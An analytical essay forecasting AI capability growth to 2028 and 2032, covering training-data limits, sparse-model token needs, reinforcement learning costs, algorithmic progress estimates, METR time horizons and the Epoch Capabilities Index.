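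These dates are close to Todd's, though they don't depend on money or power, and they apply only to public text written by people. Epoch AI's 2024 feasibility study also counted images and video. It assumed there were about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video online, with each image or second worth about 22 tokens, which would add about 400 trillion tokens. Its final range for 2030 was 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens, enough for training runs of 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. Even the low end covers the trend to 2028, but it falls short of the 2 × 10^29 FLOP expected in 2030. The range is wide because Epoch AI was unsure how much data exists, how much of it is good enough, how many times a model can usefully repeat it and how few tokens can encode an image. Epoch AI also cautioned that images and video may do little to improve reasoning.

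Private messages and closed social media hold perhaps another two quadrillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that training on this data would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. It would also gravely violate people's privacy.

### Sparse models need more text

The estimate for 2028 assumes dense models, which use every parameter to process every token. The largest open models are now mixtures of experts. These divide layers into many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few for each token. Only the active parameters count towards compute, so a developer can train a much larger model with the same compute. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, for example, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion for each token.

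Vladimir Nesov worked out what this does to the demand for text in *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong:

1. The Chinchilla ratio of 20 came from runs of about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. At 4 × 10^25 FLOP, Meta found that 40 tokens per parameter worked best for Llama 3.1 405B.
2. According to a January 2025 paper, a model with one in 32 of its parameters active does best with about six times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model.
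3. Multiplying the two gives 40 × 6 = 240 tokens per active parameter.
4. The text required is then √(240C ÷ 6).

The same formula gives the requirement for other kinds of model, in trillions of tokens:

| Model | Tokens per active parameter | Run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP | Run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, Chinchilla ratio | 20 | 120 | 410 |
| Dense, Llama 3 ratio | 40 | 160 | 580 |
| One parameter in 8 active | 120 | 280 | 1,000 |
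| One parameter in 32 active | 240 | 400 | 1,400 |

Nesov expected that a single OpenAI site could handle the smaller run in 2026, and thought the larger run might follow in 2028 or 2029. The figure of 40 is the least certain number, because Meta measured it on its own data and the optimum may differ for other datasets.

Repeating text helps up to a point. A 2023 study found that five passes over the same text worked about as well as one pass over five times as much text, and that up to 15 passes were still somewhat useful. Qwen 3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens and Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion. Five passes over that much text would supply at most 200 trillion tokens, half of what the smaller run needs. The larger run would take 14 passes over 100 trillion tokens, which Nesov doubts would work well.

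One commenter objected that the 2023 experiments used less than a trillion tokens. A collection 40 times larger may already contain many explanations of most things, in which case repeating it would add less. Nesov replied that training twice on good text can be better than training once on poor text. In the 2023 study, a model trained twice on the half of a collection that most resembled Wikipedia did better than one trained once on the whole collection.

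Newer measurements support the direction of Nesov's argument. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reports that at each of five compute budgets, sparser models did best with more total parameters but fewer active ones, which means more training tokens for the same compute. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) offers a theory in which adding experts mostly changes the constants in the scaling law rather than the exponents. If that is right, sparse models need several times as much text as dense models at any given scale, but their need for text grows no faster.

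Developers use even more text than Nesov's ratio implies. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a Chinese open model, gives 15.5 trillion training tokens for 32 billion active parameters, or about 480 per active parameter. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on more than 32 trillion tokens, or about 650 per active parameter. Both models have roughly one parameter in 32 active. Overtraining probably explains much of the excess, so these ratios don't show what is optimal. Sparsity is also still increasing. Kimi (2026) uses 16 of 896 experts at a time in its K3 model, or one in 56.

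By Nesov's ratio, the 3 × 10^27 FLOP that Colossus 2 could deliver in 100 days would require about 350 trillion tokens, slightly more than the effective stock. A company that used that much compute to pretrain on text alone would already run short. It could still train a denser model, which needs less than half as much text, but the result would be somewhat worse for the same money. It could also use the compute for training that doesn't rely on human text, such as reinforcement learning, which now takes up most of the leading companies' training compute.

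### How models make their own training data

Developers already stretch scarce text by rewriting it. The Chinese guide *论文专题讲解:Kimi K2* (2025) ("Paper walkthrough: Kimi K2") explains that the model's developers rephrased good texts on mathematics and general knowledge in varied styles instead of repeating them. Rephrasing gives a model more ways to learn a fact but adds no new facts.

Models can also write new training material, known as synthetic data. In 2024, OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year. Epoch AI estimated that creating a full training set of sufficient quality would take about as much compute as the training itself, doubling the total. That increase would be manageable, but models that train repeatedly on their own unfiltered output tend to become more uniform and less accurate, so developers need some way to discard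 the bad output.

In mathematics and programming, a computer can do this. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks turns the checking into a loop:

1. The model receives a problem and writes several solutions, perhaps eight.
2. A program gives each solution a reward r of 1 if the answer is correct or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise.
3. The training algorithm compares each reward with the group's average. In GRPO, a widely used method, the result is A = (r − mean) ÷ standard deviation.
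4. The algorithm adjusts the parameters to make solutions with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely.
5. The updated model tries the next problems.

If two of the eight solutions are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct solution gets a score of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The training text consists of the model's own attempts, so more compute produces more of it. Developers still need problems, but one of the coding models discussed below learned from only 12,000. The loop also needs a reliable checker, and whether the gains spread to work without one is a separate question.

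### Does this training add abilities or only bring them out?

If reinforcement learning only makes a model better at using what it learned in pretraining, a shortage of text would eventually limit it too. This is the conclusion of Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, a study led from Tsinghua University. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each try, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries is

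1 − 0.99^256 ≈ 92%

A high k can therefore reveal abilities that a single attempt would almost always miss.

Yue and colleagues compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained further by reinforcement learning, on mathematics, code and visual problems. The reinforcement-trained versions solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its reinforcement-trained version when each was given 128 attempts. In one training run, the single-attempt score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

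In mathematics, a model can reach the right number by bad reasoning, so lucky guesses could have produced this pattern. To check, the researchers read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one solution was sound. They also found that the base model assigned a fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests that it could have written them itself. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written reasoning, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

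Yue and colleagues tested only small models and short training runs, and left open whether much more reinforcement learning would change the result. A year later, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the finding for the ordinary method, which lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 percentage points. The paper traced part of the problem to step 3 of the loop. When all attempts at a problem fail, every score is 0, so the hardest problems, from which the model could learn most, drop out of training.

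To fix this, they found problems at the edge of the model's ability, showed it a teacher model's worked solutions to 20 of them, and then resumed reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 points higher than the base models'. So a few examples can raise the ceiling, at least for models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. But the strongest model in the world has no stronger teacher, so its developers would have to get the examples from human experts, or from the model itself after a very long search.

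The mathematical results of 2026 suggest that leading developers have found a way around the problem. In October, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about how closely computers can approximate the best answers to hard problems. According to Scott Aaronson's "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. A December 2026 count by djbinder, "Quantifying the mathocalypse", found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems had been solved in six months.

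These results don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the base models had also improved and the systems could reason for a very long time. But if the base models could already find such proofs, they were capable of far more than the Tsinghua tests could detect. In that case, whether reinforcement learning created the ability or uncovered it matters little for a forecast to 2028.

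### What does each further gain cost?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, accepts that reinforcement learning works and argues that it is about to become too expensive. His estimate, which Ord sets out in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, begins with two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Both show the model's score on a mathematics competition against compute:

- 100 times more test-time compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%.
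- 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%.

The second line is half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% by reinforcement learning alone would take 100 × 100 = 10,000 times more compute. OpenAI's later chart for o3 fits this, rising from 26% to 88% as compute increases 10,000-fold.

Ord then compares this with pretraining, where each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more compute than the one before. Earlier research suggests that 1,000 times more test-time compute gives about the same benefit as one of these steps. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many powers of ten as test-time compute, so it needs 1,000,000 times more compute for the same benefit.

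Early gains from reinforcement learning were nearly free because companies started out spending so little on it. Raising its cost from 1% to 10% of the cost of pretraining increases the total cost of training by only 9%. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase makes the whole training run 5.5 times as expensive. Based on xAI's figures, Grok 4 seems to have reached equal spending on the two in July 2025. In November 2025, Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning before companies could no longer scale reinforcement learning cheaply.

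Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the evidence was thin. Ord had estimated his slopes from a handful of points on company charts, which came from a time when OpenAI had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In one comparison, at much smaller scale, a newer method improved more than twice as much as GRPO for each tenfold increase in compute.

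The dates depend heavily on the slope. If training compute grows fourfold a year, a millionfold increase would take ten years, from late 2025 to about 2035. Doubling the slope would cut the required increase to a thousandfold, which would take five years, until about 2030. On either estimate, reinforcement learning alone would not deliver a full GPT-sized step by 2028 unless algorithms improve even faster.

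The mathematical results are weaker evidence against Ord than against the Tsinghua study. He expected one or two more jumps, with later gains coming from longer thinking. OpenAI's models used 100 billion tokens on one open problem, which fits that expectation. No company has published how much reinforcement learning it used to train its 2026 models, so outsiders can't tell whether the gains took less of it than his estimate implies.

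### Is longer thinking affordable?

If progress depends on models thinking longer, users pay for the extra thinking each time they run a model, whereas a company pays for training once. In Ord's example from Anthropic's Claude models, reinforcement learning made it worthwhile to use chains of reasoning about 30 times longer, and most of the improvement came from the extra length. Models might therefore reach longer time horizons on METR's tasks only at prices nobody would pay.

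In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord tried to measure this by taking a METR chart of time horizon against spending and dividing cost by task length. A human software engineer cost about $120 an hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of 1.5 hours. Across the models, hourly costs seemed to rise with the time horizon. Ord warned that the chart covered few models and that METR had estimated the OpenAI prices from those of o1, an expensive model.

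Rising bills can have two causes, according to *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. A model may use more compute for the same task, which can't continue indefinitely, or it may take on a longer task, for which a person would also charge more. Redwood Research suspected that longer tasks explained most of the progress in 2025, with the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad a likely exception.

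A later analysis on Redwood's blog, *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting …*, tested this with METR's data on individual tasks. For each model, the author took the successful attempts at tasks close to its 50% time horizon and divided the AI's cost by the cost of a person doing the same work. The ratio was roughly 3% for current models and did not trend upward as horizons lengthened from minutes to hours. At $120 an hour, eight hours of human work would cost $960, and the AI would do it for about $29. When the author counted only successes that cost less than 1/32 of the human price, time horizons still doubled about every three months.

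The gap between 3% and Ord's figures comes largely from his method. He divided the budget needed to reach a model's maximum horizon by the length of that horizon. But the horizon depends partly on a few successes on much longer tasks, which the budget must also cover. GPT-5's median cost for a successful task of one to two hours was $1.29, while Ord's method required a budget of more than $10. By the author's calculation, his method overstated hourly costs by a factor of 9 to 64.

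The Redwood analysis is more convincing because it uses the cost of particular tasks. Its 3% is still a favourable figure because it leaves out failed attempts, which may be more expensive, and the time people spend identifying them. Including the failures raised the ratio for some reasoning models but produced no upward trend. The author also had to estimate costs from token counts and list prices, and the analysis predates GPT-6 Astra.

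The price of a given level of ability also falls quickly, by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year according to Epoch AI. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, at around a third of the cost. A system too expensive to use at its release could become affordable within a year or two, although benchmarks may overstate the ability of small, cheap models.

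AI research may be harder than METR's usual tasks because the experiments themselves need compute. METR has begun measuring an "expenditure horizon", which compares what people and AI agents achieve for the same money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first results as underwhelming. They come from a single task, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and newer models may do better.

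## How much do better algorithms add, and can they keep improving?

The effective-compute calculation multiplies growth in training compute by about 3x a year to account for better algorithms. Outsiders can estimate compute from chip sales and satellite images, but they can only infer algorithmic progress from the models that companies release, and their estimates of it vary enormously.

### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

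Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less training compute is needed each year to reach a fixed level of performance. If reaching a given score takes 9 × 10^23 FLOP one year and 3 × 10^23 the next, algorithms have improved 3x. The measure counts anything that saves training compute, including better data, so it covers more than algorithms.

Todd illustrated his figure with image-recognition models. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, found a similar rate for language models, and most later work starts from their estimate. They gathered 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with known scores at predicting standard collections of text. Few of the models had matching scores, so the researchers fitted a scaling law with time built into it:

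L = E + A · N_eff^(−α) + B · D_eff^(−β)

Here L is the prediction error, and N_eff and D_eff are the "effective" numbers of parameters and training tokens. The effective numbers grow by a constant percentage each year even if the real numbers stay the same. The growth rate that best fits the data is the rate of algorithmic progress.

By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.7x a year, with a range of 1.8x to 6.3x. Over five years, that range compounds to a gain of between 18x and 10,000x.

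Even this range depends on the assumption that all companies have equally good methods at any given date. Anson Ho, one of the lead authors, has since called that assumption clearly false in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). He cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate could be up to nine times lower.

### Cheaper training, cheaper use and new methods

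Later estimates are mostly higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 38 benchmarks into one capability score, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and found that the compute needed for a given score fell about 6x a year. This estimate depends on how much extra compute raises capability, which they could measure in only three families of Meta's Llama models. The estimate was 4x a year based on one family and 20x based on another. In February 2026, Ho's best guess, counting all stages of training, was 10x a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2x and 50x.

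The highest figures instead measure how quickly developers match an existing level of ability with less compute. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimated this rate at 16x to 60x a year in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). His results for different levels of ability ranged from 2x to 30,000x a year, and a commenter on the LessWrong version took this spread as a sign that the method was unreliable.

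Catching up is also easier than leading, because a follower can train on a stronger model's outputs. An early example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of an older model, BERT, with about 3% of the training compute, but could not have been made that way without BERT. Catch-up rates are therefore a much better measure of how fast an ability spreads than of how fast the best models improve.

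Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, found the same divide among 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. Methods shared across the industry reduced the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5x a year. The savings mattered most for small models. At the frontier, more compute explained 80–90% of performance. That share is probably too high, because the best early model in their data was a 70-billion-parameter Llama, although the far larger GPT-4 came out in the same period. Starting from a smaller model makes the later growth in compute look bigger.

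The price of using AI is falling faster than the cost of training it. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a fixed level of performance has dropped 47% a quarter for three years, or about 13x a year. Cheaper chips and competition between sellers account for part of the drop. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites an estimate that, with both effects removed, better algorithms lower the price about 3x a year. Lower prices let more people use existing abilities, but they advance the frontier only indirectly, by making long chains of reasoning and large amounts of reinforcement learning affordable.

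New methods can make the most capable models better. The largest recent example is reasoning training, which Epoch AI estimated was equivalent to roughly a tenfold increase in pretraining compute on some science and mathematics tests. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, that is as big an improvement as the transformer, the network design that nearly all language models have used since Google researchers introduced it in 2017. The improvement came suddenly and raised the cost of each answer, and an annual average spreads it over years that had no comparable gain.

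### Why the gain depends on scale

Ho and Besiroglu's rate implies that algorithms improved about 22,000-fold in a decade. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the inventions responsible. They trained small transformers, removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the transformer itself, cut it by a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, the older type of network that transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7. Even with generous allowances for improvements the team could not test, the total stayed below 100.

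Most of the missing gain seems to come from scale. To reach a modest level of performance, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. To reach a better one, it needed 29 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues extended the two lines to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, and got:

- LSTM to transformer: 352x
- the Chinchilla balance between parameters and data: 3.7x
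- everything else: 2.6x

The product is about 3,400. Measured in powers of ten, the first two changes account for 88% of it.

The 352 is the weakest number because the largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, the extrapolation covers about five powers of ten, and few people have studied how to scale LSTMs well. Still, the two changes accounted for most of the total when the researchers varied the difference between the slopes by 25%. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports that efficiency doubled more slowly for small models, about every 13 months at a fixed 10^18 FLOP instead of every 8, and that nearly all of the gain came from the transformer.

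Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, experimented with training data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not. They took one openly published training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and the newest recipe by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it by a factor of only about 15, or 1.57x a year, so the gains overlapped here too.

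Better data may matter less to large models, which can train on more low-quality text without harm. The supply of better data is also limited, because most of these collections are subsets of the same web archive, which developers can't keep filtering indefinitely. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data or reinforcement learning, which have driven much of the progress since 2024.

### Do compute and algorithms multiply?

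Forecasters still usually treat the two as independent. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, multiplies 1.5x a year for better chips, 2.5x for more spending and 3x for algorithms, and rounds the result down to 10x. The estimates above give very different answers when combined with five years of fourfold growth in training compute:

| Estimate | Algorithms, per year | Effective compute after five years |
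|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.57x | 9,800x |
| Gundlach and colleagues, pretraining to 2023 | 2.1x | 42,000x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024, pretraining | 2.7x | 145,000x |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared methods | 3.5x | 540,000x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, combined benchmarks | 6x | 8 million x |
| Epoch AI, all training | 10x | 100 million x |

Error falls with the logarithm of compute or more slowly, so the estimates are best compared in powers of ten. They range from about four to eight, and Todd's figure of 250,000 is 5.4 powers of ten. The low estimates mostly leave out reasoning training, and the high ones rely on benchmarks that developers may have trained their models to do well on.

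If algorithmic gains depend on scale, multiplying them by growth in compute also counts part of that growth twice. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of transformers whose design stays the same while their training compute grows at the historical rate of 4.1x a year. Their algorithms appear to improve 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against other transformers.

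Suppose scale-dependent gains account for 1.63x of the 3x in Todd's calculation. New ideas then account for 3 ÷ 1.63, or about 1.8x. While compute grows about fourfold a year, the total is still 12x a year. If compute growth fell to 2x and algorithmic gains didn't depend on it, the total would be 2 × 3 = 6x. With scale-dependence, the 1.63x shrinks to about 1.27x, so the total is 2 × 1.27 × 1.8, or roughly 4.7x.

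The choice of baseline also affects Todd's comparison with the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. GPT-4 used about 10,000 times as much training compute as GPT-2, so algorithms supplied only about 30x of the 300,000x total gain. In the projected step to 2028, compute supplies 1,000x and algorithms have to supply at least 250x. GPT-2 and GPT-4 were both transformers, so transformers' growing lead over LSTMs contributed nothing to the difference between them. If only the 1.8x from new ideas counts, the earlier step comes to about 5.1 powers of ten, and the projected one would be smaller but still large, at about 4.3.

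Recent models suggest that progress does not depend too strongly on compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 because it focused on the later stages of training a smaller model. GPT-5 still scored far higher on the combined benchmark scale. Better data and reasoning training are a more plausible explanation for this than scale. Gundlach and colleagues' study, which stops at 2023, covers neither in any depth.

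### How often do new drivers appear?

Todd claims that researchers find a new driver of progress every year or two, which holds if a driver is any new way of turning compute into ability. Reinforcement learning from human ratings made chatbots usable in 2022. Reasoning training and longer thinking both arrived with o1 in 2024, and could count as one driver or two. Agents became useful for paid work soon afterwards.

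Changes as valuable as the transformer are rarer. The transformer and reasoning training are the clearest cases, which makes two in the ten years from 2017 to 2026. If such discoveries come at random at a rate of 0.2 a year, the chance of at least one more is:

- by 2028: 1 − e^(−0.4) ≈ 33%
- by 2032: 1 − e^(−1.2) ≈ 70%

At Todd's rate, the chance by 2028 would be 63–86%. Two cases are too few to establish a rate, and the number of people looking has grown. Companies also now publish less about their methods, so one may already be using a fifth driver. Even so, his rate better supports expecting steady, smaller additions than expecting another change like reasoning training by 2028.

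New sources of algorithmic progress also depend on earlier advances. Reasoning training first required good base models, so Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, counts its success as partly a breakthrough in data.

### Researchers, experiments and harder ideas

Algorithmic progress takes researchers and the computing power to test their ideas. Todd used company size as a rough measure of the research workforce. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in 2025, or 78% a year, though these totals include people who do no research. At that rate, it would have about 17,000 employees in 2028 and 170,000 in 2032. A workforce of 17,000 is ordinary for a large technology company, but 170,000 would probably exceed the number of people able to do the work.

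Even a steady rate of progress needs growing inputs, as Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, shows with an economic model of AI research. Researchers can find each idea only once, and they have already made some of the easiest gains, such as deleting duplicate pages from training data. Ignoring work that researchers duplicate, the relationship is

efficiency ∝ (total research effort so far)^r

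where r is the number of times efficiency doubles when total effort doubles. Tadepalli estimates r at 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. For efficiency to keep tripling every year, research effort must grow by a factor of 3^(1/r) a year. That is 2.8x at his central estimate, 1.5x at the top of the interval and more than 11x at the bottom.

At the central estimate, even staff growth of 78% a year, which is OpenAI's rate, would by itself sustain progress of only about 1.9x a year. Much of the rest has presumably come from growing computing power, which lets each researcher run more and larger experiments.

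Large experiments are hard to avoid. Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale. Small experiments can also understate an idea's value, as with the transformer, whose advantage was modest in small models. Suppose a convincing test takes 1% of the compute of the largest training run. If that run's compute grows 4x a year and a company's total compute grows 3x, the number of tests the company can run falls by a quarter each year.

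### How soon would a compute slowdown reach algorithms?

Slower growth in compute would slow algorithmic progress in two stages. Gains that depend on scale would shrink in the same year that growth in the largest training runs slowed. The discovery of new algorithms would slow later, because researchers would still have a large stock of recent work to build on.

Tadepalli's relationship can be used to estimate how quickly efficiency gains would slow if research effort had been growing 2.8x a year and then stopped growing. After growth that fast, the total effort so far equals only about one year of work at the current level, so another year roughly doubles it. Efficiency would then improve 2.1x in the first year instead of 3x, then 1.6x in the second and 1.4x in the third. The slowdown would reach released models somewhat later, since new methods have to wait for the next large training run,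 which can take up to nine months.

A complete stop is an extreme case. If effort kept growing 1.5x a year, algorithmic progress would eventually settle at about 1.5x a year too. Either way, a slowdown that began in 2028 would hardly affect that year's models, but by 2032 it would have removed most of the algorithmic growth in Todd's sum, unless AI systems were doing much of the research by then.

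## What do the capability trends predict for 2028 and 2032?

Forecasters can extrapolate measured abilities rather than infer future abilities from compute and algorithms. They mostly use two measures, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and both have risen faster since 2024.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon with a set of 170 tasks. Of these, 66 are single steps that take a software developer less than a minute, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 take between one minute and 30 hours and come mainly from programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. For example, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about 9 minutes, and making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes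 about 8 hours. The last seven are research-engineering problems of eight hours each.

The measurement has four steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks. METR gathered more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, and took the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. For 21 tasks, researchers estimated the length instead.
2. Each AI model attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure.
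3. The researchers fit a curve to each model's results: p = σ(β · (log h − log t)). Here p is the chance of success, t the task's length for a person, β the steepness of the curve and σ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon.
4. They plot the horizons against the models' release dates and fit a straight line to the logarithms.

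The horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025, doubling every 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240 days). Horizons at 80% reliability were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate.

A time horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the model works on it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, when agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

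### Faster growth since 2024

In January 2026, METR revised the task set. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) uses 228 tasks, including 31 that take a person eight hours or more, up from 14. The seven-month doubling still fits the whole period since 2019, but the recent trend is much steeper:

| Task set | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2019–2025 | 207 days |
| Version 1.1, with older results for the earliest models | Since 2019 | 196 days |
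| Version 1.1 | Since 2023 | 131 days |
| Version 1.1 | Since 2024 | 89 days |

Some of the trend's steepness comes from the choice of tasks. The original task set gave doubling times of 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024, and the revised set shortened both by about a fifth. The revision lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. Growth since 2024 was still much faster than one doubling every seven months on both sets.

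The most likely cause of the speedup is reinforcement learning. The essay *METR Time Horizons*, a response to the January figures, put growth at about 10x a year, compared with about 3x before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of compute spending and companies could no longer increase it so cheaply. That slowdown has not appeared yet. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports METR's latest doubling time as 3.6 months, which is still 10x a year.

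That figure comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November 2026 METR update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. It adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the earlier sets. GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about 40 hours, or a working week, at the 50% reliability METR uses for its headline figures. If the earlier ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons still holds, Astra's 80% horizon would be roughly 7 to 10 hours.

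Before that update, METR had reached the limit of what it could reliably measure. In May 2026, it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

There are no reliable public figures for the size of Mythos's pretraining run or the reinforcement learning that followed it, so we can't tell how much of its improvement came from a larger pretraining run. It also isn't clear that Mythos improved faster than the trend. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours in February, and a four-month doubling would have raised the record to about 20 hours by early May. On the ECI, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was within a point of the existing trend in June. A larger pretraining run may have helped Anthropic stay on the trend, but these figures give no reason to forecast faster progress than the trend predicts.

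### From 16 hours to 2028 and 2032

Sixteen hours in mid-2026 is a reasonable starting point, since it is the longest horizon that METR considered measurable at the time. The horizon m months later is

16 × 2^(m ÷ doubling time)

The end of 2028 is 30 months from the starting point. By then, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 19.5 if it doubles every seven months (4.3 doublings), or about 181 if it doubles every four months (7.5 doublings).

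| Doubling time | Month-long tasks (167 hours) | End of 2028 | End of 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | June 2028 | 310 hours (8 working weeks) | 36,000 hours (18 working years) |
| 4 months | August 2027 | 2,900 hours (1.4 working years) | 12 million hours (5,900 working years) |

Starting from Astra's 40 hours in September 2026 and using the 3.6-month doubling gives an even higher figure for 2028, about 7,200 hours.

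Kwa and colleagues chose one month as a threshold because new employees typically need about that long to become useful. An AI with a one-month horizon might learn the background to a job as a person does. Their central estimate for reaching that horizon was mid-2029, and even the slow trend now reaches it about a year earlier. On both trends, AI could complete month-long software tasks by the end of 2028, though only with 50% reliability.

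The figures for 2032 mean much less. The four-month trend passes 80,000 hours, about the length of a 40-year career, in August 2030, and nobody can time a person on a longer task. Organisations divide projects of that size among many people, but METR excludes work that splits easily into independent parts. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The slow trend is still below a full career in 2032, but its figure of 18 years of uninterrupted work by one programmer is hardly a useful measure either.

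Measurement becomes impractical much sooner. Paying one person to attempt a 2,900-hour task would cost about $416,000 at $144 an hour, the engineer's salary that Kwa and colleagues used to compare costs. The attempt would also take well over a year, and newer models would be available by then.

Extending the steady doubling trend also can't give a date for AGI. An AI that could do everything human experts can do, with at least 50% success, would have an infinite 50% time horizon, because no task would be too long for it. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so if developers build such a system, the trend must at some point become faster than exponential, and we can't tell when from the past doubling rate.

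### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale, without using the time people take to do tasks. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark, which gives the expected score for a model of a given overall ability. Scores on easy benchmarks reach their ceiling at low ability, and scores on hard ones start to rise only at high ability, so together the benchmarks can compare models across a wider range of ability than any single one could. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

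| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 162 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

Record scores rose by 6 points a year among models without reasoning training, and Epoch AI finds that they have risen by 14 points a year among reasoning models. The reasoning-model trend, fitted before Astra's release, predicted a record score of about 168 for mid-November 2026, with a 90% interval of 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 scored at the very top of that range. Its score might be an early sign of another acceleration, but it is only one data point, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart note in Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*.

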